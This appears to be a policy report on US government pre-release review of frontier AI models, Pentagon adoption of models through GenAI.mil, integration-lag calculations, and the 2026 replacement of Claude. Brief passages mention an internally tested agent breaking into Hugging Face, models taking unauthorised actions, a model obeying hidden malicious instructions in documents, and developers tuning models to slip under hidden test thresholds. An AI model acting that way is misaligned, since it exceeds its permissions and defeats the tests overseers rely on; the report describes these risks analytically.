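Under the last part of section 3, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but they can still use other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer could not easily enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

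### What has happened since

OpenAI went through a similar process before the framework existed. In late June 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that the launch plan gave access to 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving customers one at a time. The preview began on 26 June, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

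OpenAI cooperated, but it did not want such government control over access to become the normal way of releasing models, according to a statement quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Altman's objection was narrower. In a post reported by teiss, he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Under the order's wording, developers and officials choose partners together, but a company has much less say than that suggests if officials approve each customer.

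The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day its staff went over the text with invited companies. Only participating companies would see the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

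In one decision that became public, the White House told developers that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. On the same day, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. The exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so the last good time to test an open-weight model is before its release.

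The NSA has been eager to take up its new role. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. He did not say whether any company had yet supplied an unreleased model through the programme. The New York Times reported that month that the agency was also trying out versions of Mythos itself, to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore has its own reasons to want early access to a model, and perhaps to want others' access delayed, while it also decides whether the model is dangerous enough for special handling. The order's rules on use could restrain the agency from acting on those interests, but the public can't read the detailed terms.

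CAISI's position is less settled. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) recounts a May 2026 Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters still describes the centre as having a role in the framework. These changes make it harder for a developer to know whose answer is final.

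*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, made the most serious claim about the system in practice. It reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article names no models, gives no dates and cites no source for the claim, so readers can't tell whether "several" includes publicly known cases such as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. If it refers to others, officials have been blocking products without any public record.

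Two days later the NSA replied in a statement to Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the companies as collaboration against foreign spies. In the quoted statement, the agency did not say whether anyone in the government had rejected a model. It could also sincerely believe that it was helping the industry as a whole even if a review delayed particular releases.

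### Secret thresholds and voluntary access

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that only half of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA decides whether the model counts as covered, using what Koopman called "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). His objection is weaker for unreleased models, since the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on a model that nobody has given it, but it applies fully to models already in use. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, also objects that the threshold is secret, and adds that voluntary access can become compulsory.

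Keeping the tests themselves secret is reasonable for several reasons. A published hacking test would show foreign governments which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps which flaws it knows about. Public test questions also tend to end up in training data, after which a high score means little. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Companies will probably also share more with a government they trust to keep trade secrets.

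None of these reasons requires secrecy about procedure. The government could publish who may take part, how long officials have to answer, how a developer asks for a second look and what makes a company a trusted partner. This would reveal very little to an adversary while giving smaller developers a lot of information that they need to plan a launch and that only their larger competitors have now. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked for publication, and notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

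Cairncross argues that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption, whereas a "flexible, adaptable structure" lets the government and companies exchange information and respond quickly. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but it doesn't rule out publishing a flexible procedure and amending it when necessary.

The complaint that voluntary access isn't really voluntary has more evidence behind it. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the events of June and July amount to licensing. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market on 12 June, OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later, and the broad launch waited for the administration's approval. Conner thinks OpenAI must have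 noticed what had happened to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware also relays a claim from unnamed sources that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval.

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic cut off its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. That fear may explain why the company accepted terms it openly disliked. It is hard to refuse a request from officials who have just shown that they can shut down a competitor's product, whether or not they mean it as a threat.

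Conner wants the government to keep its power to act but, like Anthropic, which has asked for a clear statutory process, wants that power set out in law. Congress would define a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This arrangement would be formally more coercive than the present one, but a developer might be safer under it in practice because it would know what officials could demand and could appeal. The law would also give the government a stronger basis for acting if a company refused to cooperate over a truly dangerous model.

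### Models kept for internal use

The order's 30 days count back from the date a developer plans to release a covered model to trusted partners. If the developer plans no such release, there is no date to count from. The developer may still ask the government whether the model is covered, but the order's text sets no time for handing the model over. The unpublished framework may say more. Based on what has leaked to the press, the AI Now Institute has criticized the framework because it seems to miss many of the central safety concerns, including harmful abilities in models that companies are still building or testing.

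A model can do damage before its developer releases it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was part of an internal test. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and the company's staff can misuse the model. Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so an undetected fault in one model may affect its successor.

Anthropic recently postponed a new model for six weeks and limited employees' use of it because, without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorised actions such as hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company may extend the delay in January. The delay looks responsible, but under the order, when a developer postpones a release because it is worried about a model, the deadline for giving the government access also moves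 back. Officials could therefore see the most worrying models later than others.

Companies can share information earlier. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that bears on encryption, in private conversations that VandeHei dates to the summer. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access to its models similar to that of its employees. These measures depend on the company's judgement about what is worth reporting and whom to give access. Outside evaluators can improve that judgement, but their access doesn't give the government a right to see anything.

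The simplest fix would be to start the testing window when a company's staff begin using a model widely, or when the company first uses it to help train another. Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before that second step, which would give the government a convenient time to test. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that new legislation could let CAISI decide when a developer must pause. Starting earlier would give the government many more models to test, including some that would never be released, and each new point of access would create another opportunity for theft. Officials could test only models with strong hacking abilities, but they would have to rely on the developer's own early tests to identify them.

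## Bringing a new model into government systems

Testing helps officials judge how dangerous a model is, but government staff can't use the model until their agency has a contract with the developer, approved computers to run it on, a security authorisation, some evidence that it is good at the agency's work, and a way for staff to log in. Integration lag is the time between a model's public release and the day staff can use it on a given network. It can differ between two networks in the same agency, because each needs its own hosting and authorisation.

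Much of the public evidence about bringing new models into government systems comes from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have all reached its unclassified version, but at very different speeds.

### The July 2025 contracts

The Pentagon awarded its first contracts to four AI developers long before most of its staff could use their models. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads its work on AI, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The CDAO made the awards under its own authority and presented this as proof that the Pentagon could buy new technology as fast as it develops.

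According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, the awards were two-year "other transaction agreements". These are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, and the Pentagon often uses them for prototypes. If a prototype works, the agency can often move to a production deal without a new competition.

The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not say which missions the workflows would support. The documents released to The Intercept show that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics and intelligence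 to combat. Such a broad scope makes it easier to add work later by amendment, as the Pentagon and OpenAI did in February 2026.

The released papers reveal less about the limits on that work. The government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's contract, and the papers for Google and xAI have no such section. The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so they may have agreed to unpublished oversight terms. The papers also included drafts with a request to OpenAI for fewer refusals, which both sides say was left out of the final contract.

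The contract removed only one source of delay. The Pentagon launched its version of ChatGPT 413 days after announcing the awards.

The CDAO also listed some faster ways to get a model. Combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defence secretary's office could use several models through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage. Other staff could use models built into data platforms they already had, such as the Maven system. These products already had contracts and ran on authorised systems. The drawback is that the company running the product has a say in when a new model appears in it.

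### Hosting

The team then has to find a place to run the model. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous". The team has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it. DISA builds this environment, while the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

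OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a custom version of ChatGPT on authorised government cloud infrastructure. Data from GenAI.mil would stay there, and OpenAI would not use it to train its public models. Google instead runs government work on its commercial cloud, using software rather than separate data centres to keep it apart from other customers' work. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that this lets Google get its commercial software accredited faster than its competitors can.

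Dahut was promoting Google's product, but the reasoning is sound. If the government service runs on the same software as the public one, engineers have less to rebuild when a new model comes out. An agency can save even more time on a classified network by using a site already approved for secret work. For example, a later model that fits on the machines Microsoft prepared for GPT-4 shouldn't need another 18 months of work.

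Hosting also affects what staff can do with a model. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for fighting, and the Pentagon is testing other tools for that.

### Security authorisation

A system on one of the Pentagon's commercial clouds needs two approvals, and there is no standard time for getting them. Officials can save the most time through reciprocity, which means accepting the evidence behind an earlier authorisation instead of collecting it again.

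In the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to work with the Pentagon's chief information officer on "rapid ATO [authority to operate] reciprocity". He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

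Reciprocity makes sense for the parts of a system that stay the same, such as the building, the servers, the encryption and the login system. It is harder to justify for the model. A new model might obey malicious instructions hidden in a document, even if the old model would have ignored them, or it might use its access to other software in unexpected ways. An official can therefore reuse most of the old evidence but should ask for new tests of how the model behaves.

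Features often need approval separately from the model. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed on 24 September 2026, lists 18 features, all authorised at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. But 11 of them were still awaiting DISA's review at the Pentagon's impact level 4, including a research agent, several connections to outside data, and Agent Designer, a tool for building AI agents. Agencies can switch off some of the features that have no authorisation at all, but not others. Google advises agencies to train staff not to use the ones that can't be switched off, which is a weak safeguard on a system with many users.

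This list is hard to reconcile with what the Pentagon was already doing. By April, its staff had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and Nextgov/FCW reported that these had authority to operate at level 5, which is stricter than level 4. An official may have accepted the risk for GenAI.mil in particular without waiting for DISA to finish reviewing the general product. The rules allow this, and it is much faster, but it relies more on one official's judgement.

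An agency can also start the authorisation paperwork before the model is public. If its security staff get access to the model during the 30-day review window, and the terms of that access allow it, they could finish part of the authorisation by release day.

### Trying the model on real work

Security officials can decide whether a model is safe to run, but its future users can better judge whether it helps. The Pentagon let GenAI.mil users work with Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview mode for several weeks before making it fully available. This saved time because they could try the model on real tasks while the remaining preparations continued.

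The Pentagon has given only anecdotes about the results. A user at Navy Recruiting Command said Gemini had cut the time to build a personnel database from several years to three months. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency reported drafting statements of work in hours instead of weeks. Neither example compares a new model with the one it replaced, a comparison an agency needs before switching. One defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, which suggests the best model depends on the task.

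An agency could prepare for this step well in advance by collecting a few hundred typical tasks with known good answers. It could then run them on each new model as soon as it had access. Putting together the first set would take some effort, but after that a comparison might take only days.

### Giving staff access

Staff can get access to a model very quickly once it is authorised. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), GenAI.mil was for all military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, with free training for employees. Some staff at first doubted that the tool was genuine, but posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth reassured them, according to an account published by Joint Base San Antonio.

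A new model may be less useful than an older one if it cannot access the same records. In June 2026, CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving the data from GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching Pentagon policies, into GenAI.mil, "starting with Gemini Enterprise". A competing model added later may have to wait for access to that data.

### GenAI.mil's first nine months

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Gemini for Government. Google Cloud (2025) said it gave the Pentagon the controls required for data at impact level 5. Dahut said the portal had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials promised to add Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon. A dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use then ended the plan to add Claude.

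OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming. In mid-June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the launch was expected in early July. The Pentagon released the product, called ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August, about eight weeks late and 203 days after OpenAI's announcement. Nextgov/FCW described months of security testing. The Pentagon didn't say in its announcement how long each step had taken or why the date had slipped.

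Grok for Government arrived on the same day, under the company name Starshield AI. Around the time the portal opened, the Pentagon had signed an agreement to add xAI's tool, so adding it took almost nine months. Until then, everyone on GenAI.mil had depended on Google.

The number of users grew quickly at first and then slowed.

| Date | Users |
|---|---|
| About 9 January 2026 | 1 million |
| April 2026 | More than 1.3 million |
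| 26 June 2026 | More than 1.6 million |
| 2 July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million |
| 31 August 2026 | More than 1.7 million |

The July figure comes from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The August figure, from MeriTalk, counts unique users out of more than three million personnel. A cumulative count of users can only rise, so it doesn't show how many people came back. The summer slowdown may mean that most people who wanted to try the portal had already done so. The slowdown came before ChatGPT and Grok arrived, so it isn't evidence of whether a choice of models attracts more people.

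It is also hard to find out which models people were using. Google and the Pentagon named Gemini 3.1 Pro when they added it in April. But when the Department of War announced ChatGPT Mil, it described the features (chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT) without saying which version of the model they used. A product launched in August could run a model that OpenAI had released that month or one from the previous winter. Google publishes a list of models and the security rules each supports, which included Gemini 4 Argon by late September, but a model on that list isn't necessarily available on GenAI.mil.

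### Calculating integration lag

The lag for a single model is the time between its public release and the date staff got it. Whether a lag matters depends on how often better models come out. A three-month delay is a minor nuisance if the developer releases one model a year, but if it released one every month, staff would always be three models behind.

If a developer releases a new model every T days and each model reaches government staff L days after its public release, staff are on average L/T releases behind the public. After t days, the developer has released about t/T models, and staff have received the ones at least L days old, which number about (t − L)/T.

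Suppose a developer releases a new model every 150 days, and each model takes 30 days to reach government staff. Staff are then one release behind for the first 30 days after each launch and up to date for the other 120, which averages to 30/150, or 0.2 releases behind. If models instead come out every 90 days and take 180 days to reach staff, two newer models have always come out by the time one arrives, so staff are always two releases behind.

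Gemini 3.1 Pro is a real example. Google introduced its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, according to Verdict, and a photo caption in Jain (2026) gives the day as 18 November. TechInformed dates the public preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 February 2026, so T is 93 days. Dahut said GenAI.mil users got the model "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", so L is 56 days. As an outside check, Jain wrote about the update on 27 April, 67 days after the preview began, which gives a slightly longer lag.

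| Case | L (days) | T (days) | Releases behind (L/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: quick adoption, slow releases | 30 | 150 | 0.2 |
| Illustration: slow adoption, quick releases | 180 | 90 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, by Dahut's count | 56 | 93 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, by the date of Jain's article | 67 | 93 | 0.7 |

At that pace, GenAI.mil users would have Google's latest model about a third of the time and be one release behind for the rest. This is a good result for such a large organisation, but the estimate is based on one update and one interval between releases. Google was also updating a product already on the portal, while ChatGPT's 203 days covered a first installation, so the two figures don't show that Google is three or four times faster than OpenAI. The first update to ChatGPT Mil will allow a fairer comparison, if the Pentagon says which version it is.

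T should measure the time between a model and the one that replaces it for the same kind of work, because including other releases can change the answer completely. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon became generally available between 10 and 18 November 2026. Google offers Carbon for the most complex tasks and Hydrogen for speed and efficiency, so neither replaces the other. Counting all three releases would give a T of four days, and staff with a lag of 56 days would seem to be 14 releases behind.

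The formula also assumes that an agency can prepare several models at once. If an agency has only one team, which needs 180 days to prepare each model, and new models come out every 90 days, it has to skip every other release. The team starts on a model the day it comes out and finishes when that model is two releases behind. Staff then use it for another 180 days, during which one more model comes out, so they are on average 2.5 releases behind instead of 2. A second team would bring the average back to 2, even if each model still took 180 days to prepare.

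### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In the January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth directed the CDAO to agree a delivery schedule with AI vendors that would allow the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The law firm Holland & Knight reads the passage the same way in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

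At Google's pace in early 2026, a 30-day lag would leave staff an average of 0.3 releases behind, half the gap they had with Gemini 3.1 Pro. By Dahut's count, that update missed the 30-day target by almost four weeks. But users had already used it in preview for several weeks, so if the Pentagon counts a preview as deployment, the update may have come close to the target or even met it. The starting date is just as uncertain, because Google's February release was itself a preview and the count could instead start when the model became generally available. Since both sides can interpret the target so freely, it needs a written definition of when the count starts and ends.

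The memorandum also doesn't give separate targets for different networks. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to offer models "at all classification levels". Thirty days looks achievable on an unclassified cloud where the developer already has a product, but much harder on an isolated network, where staff must carry the files in by hand and may first need new machines.

Making speed a main criterion for buying gives developers a reason to prepare early. It also favours companies that own an authorised cloud, as Google does, over those that rely on someone else's. The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly, which could be too slow for a 30-day target, since a problem that comes up just after one meeting might wait most of the month for the next. Hegseth allowed the board to escalate problems "for immediate resolution", though.

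Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a model does what people intend. This is less convincing as a general rule, though it may be true of a tool for drafting travel paperwork, where a person can catch most mistakes. At Google's pace, an extra month of testing would put staff about a third of a release behind, while a model with a serious hidden fault could reach three million people. The Pentagon could keep the 30 days as the normal limit for updates to a product it already knows, and allow more time for a developer's first product or for agents that can act by themselves.

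### Procurement and computing under NSPM-11

The White House extended the same aim to the intelligence agencies in NSPM-11 but did not specify a number of days. The procurement review due by 3 October 2026 was meant to bring in models "from multiple vendors" and close "the capability gap" between the public and national security staff.

The best way to bring a new model into government systems would be to sign contracts that cover a developer's future models as well as its current one, so that a new release does not require new negotiations. Agencies could also agree on which evidence they will accept from one another. With several vendors, if one company's latest model is late, staff may already have an equally good one from a competitor. That was impossible on GenAI.mil while Gemini was the only choice.

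The White House also asked for a computing roadmap by 3 September, because new purchasing rules won't help if a government network lacks the computing capacity to run the model. The January memorandum had already promised technical standards for secure data centres and substantial Pentagon spending on computing. The standards may help sooner than new buildings, because a company that knows the requirements in advance can design a data centre to meet them.

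The roadmap was also to include a test range, a secure site where several agencies could work and share what they learned, which could shorten the trials on real work. The joint exchanges of data and models under NSPM-11 could also help, because an agency could start from another's work installing and testing a model. This would save time only if the developer's contract allows the second agency to use the model, and that agency's own official would still have to accept the risk of running it.

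## Replacing models without interrupting the work

An agency that has installed a model will soon need to replace it without interrupting its staff's work. Usually the replacement is the same developer's next model. The Pentagon had a harder job in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks. It had to change developers within months, while using Claude in a war with Iran.

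### A replacement, step by step

The agency starts by listing everything that depends on the old model. Saved prompts, staff-built agents and programs that use the model's answers are harder to find than a chat window, and a contractor's product may use the model without its users knowing. For each item, the list should give an owner, the exact model version in use and what would happen if the item were unavailable for a day, so that the agency knows where to be most careful.

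The agency then runs a fixed set of mission tasks on both models, with the same instructions and documents. Graders shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. Each task needs several runs, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The agency should also withhold some tasks from the developer, which could otherwise tune its model to pass them.

A model can get a perfect score on a fixed set of tasks and still make serious errors in use. If it makes none in n tasks, the agency can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. (If the rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.) After 300 clean results, the model could still make a serious error in one task out of 100. An office that gives it 1,000 tasks a day might then see ten serious errors daily.

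Running the two models side by side provides many more test cases. The new model receives copies of real requests, but staff act only on the old model's answers. Reviewers can concentrate on the cases where the models disagree, though they will miss mistakes that both make. If the models are running as agents, both might send the same email or change the same record, so the agency has to block the new agent's actions and record what it would have done. This stage can take almost twice the computing power, which an isolated network may not have.

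If the results are good, the agency first moves a small group of users to the new model, then moves the rest in stages. It should decide beforehand what would make it stop the rollout. It keeps the old model installed and authorised for some weeks, along with its prompts, so that staff can switch back quickly.

Going back to manual work gets harder over time. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, Stan (2026) reports that, according to Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours with AI. A command that has given those 50 people other jobs can't get them back the day a model fails. Older software may be gone too. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Palantir's Maven Smart System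 had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data.

Finally, users have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Kahn, who researches automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Kahn worries that this bias will be slightly worse early in a transition, when people are still checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. People with the most customised workflows are most at risk. Retraining should therefore show users examples of the new model's mistakes, which the side-by-side run will have produced.

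### Why a better model can break a workflow

A new model can be better than the old one on average but worse at one office's work. Suppose the old model gets 430 of 500 test tasks right and the new one gets 455. The new model might have fixed 45 failures and introduced 20 new ones. If all 20 involve the same type of intelligence report, the team that reads those reports may no longer be able to rely on the model, even though the overall score rose from 86% to 91%. The agency should count the new failures separately and check which teams they affect.

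The software around the model can also fail. A program that extracts map coordinates from the model's answers may stop working if the new model writes them in a different notation, even if the coordinates are correct. A prompt that corrected a fault in the old model, for example by telling it to be more cautious, may make the new one refuse reasonable requests. A model that reasons for longer may give better answers but miss a time limit.

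Maven had this problem on a large scale. In early March, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that the system used many prompts and workflows built with Claude. One of their sources said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

### Frozen versions and updates

An agency can freeze the model version it tested or accept the developer's updates as they arrive. With a frozen version, the evidence behind the security authorisation still applies to the system in use. If an intelligence assessment later turns out to be wrong, investigators can put the same question to the same model. But a frozen model keeps any weakness that researchers discover after its installation, and the longer the agency waits to update, the more it has to change at once.

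Automatic updates keep staff on the latest model with little effort, but the model's behaviour may change overnight. An analyst who gets a different answer on Tuesday than on Monday can't easily tell whether the facts or the model changed.

An AI system can change even when the model's weights are frozen. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, lets the company update its classifiers, and a stricter classifier could start blocking a task that the same model completed the day before. An agency that wants a stable system also has to record the versions of the classifiers, the standing instructions and the connected tools.

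Automatic updates are usually better for drafting and searching, where people check the results. For targeting, intelligence analysis or agents that act by themselves, it makes more sense to freeze a version and replace it on a schedule, with a faster route for security fixes.

### When changes need government approval

The no-disable rule requires government approval for material changes. This protects users from surprise updates, but it can also leave them on an old model because no one has completed the approval paperwork.

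The rule also creates a problem for a developer that wants to retire an old version before the agency has approved the new one. Switching off the old version would break the rule, so the developer must keep it running, perhaps for a single customer, and someone has to pay for the servers and engineers.

Contracts can make this easier, and they should start by defining "materially", which the White House left undefined. Replacing the weights is clearly a material change, unlike fixing a spelling mistake in a menu. A classifier update may or may not be material, so the parties might count it as material if it changes the results on an agreed set of tests by more than a specified amount.

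An agreed test suite also saves time on new models. The developer can run the shared part before delivery, so the agency only has to run its secret tasks and check the developer's results. The White House asked for standard testing methods that cover the "sustainment" of high-security AI systems as well as their first approval. If the methods are sound, agencies could build their suites on them and accept one another's results.

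Approval deadlines need a rule for what happens when officials miss them. For a new model, the old version should stay in service and the decision should pass automatically to a more senior official. For an urgent security fix, silence could count as approval, as long as the agency can reverse the change.

Developers should announce a version's retirement early enough for agencies to complete the whole replacement procedure. If an agency needs 30 days for tests, 30 for approval and 30 for running the models side by side, 60 days' notice forces it to skip a step. Agencies with isolated networks need longer, and should pay for extended support if they want to keep using a version after its commercial retirement.

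### The Pentagon's move off Claude

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic on 27 February 2026, after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon used Claude mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them.

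Hegseth allowed six months, until 27 August, for the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove them, and required contractors to stop using them on Pentagon work in the same period. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that a second memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days, so the deadline moved to 29 September.

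| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 0 |
| 6 March | Davies sets a 180-day deadline | 7 |
| 17 March | The Pentagon's AI chief expects to need over a month to start the transition | 18 |
| 2 April | Davies restarts the 180 days | 34 |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory notifies contractors | 132 |
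| 10 September | A senior official puts the move at about 90% complete | 195 |
| 29 September | Final deadline | 214 |
| 11 October | Palantir's technology chief says Claude has "already been replaced" | 226 |

Passing the order down took much of the 180 days. The Air Force took 49 days from the second memo to issue an order of less than a page, and 98 days had gone by the time its research laboratory sent the July notice. The laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, which gave them 54 days, though some had heard earlier. Even listing the uses was difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that an application relies on Claude.

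Finding a replacement took time too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that the Pentagon was working to install a different model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reports that in late May, experienced users in five theatre commands were comparing candidates, including models from OpenAI and Google, on a platform separate from Maven. This was sensible because people who knew the work could try the models without disturbing the system in use.

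Maven moved off Anthropic's models before the Pentagon's other systems did. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the transition was done and that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Sankar said in October that the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. If both men are right, the last systems switched between 195 and 226 days after the ban. The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was still trying out Anthropic's Mythos in August, so the break with the company wasn't complete.

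This was much faster than some people expected. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon may have saved time by putting new models into platforms that already had authorisation, or officials may have accepted more risk than usual. The Pentagon declined to discuss the details with Scientific American, so outsiders can't tell which.

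There is no good public figure for the cost of the rebuilding, though Saunders called it substantial. Palantir's Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion, but that is the size of the business affected and is little help in estimating the cost.

Accounts conflict on how much capability was lost. Brandsit's *How much does AI replacement cost?*, which repeats Saunders's estimate, describes units that went back to searching large data sets by hand in Excel, and users who found Grok inconsistent. Sankar said the replacement had "no operational impact". Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Sankar and Michael had reason to present the move as a success. The comparison with newer versions of ChatGPT may also be unfair to Anthropic, since the military may have been using an older Claude.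 A temporary loss in some units would fit all three accounts.

An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference mostly to features that GenAI.mil lacks, such as access from other software and from an email inbox. GenAI.mil never had Claude, so this account is better evidence of the portal's limits than of the migration's effects.

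Other departments also switched models, not always to a current one. The State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

The ban also removed the usual option of returning to the old model if its replacement failed. After the deadline, commanders needed an exemption to use Claude again. Anthropic was challenging the ban in court, and a ruling in its favour might have forced agencies to undo their work. That risk fell only in late September, when an appeals court sided with the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

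### Several suppliers or one

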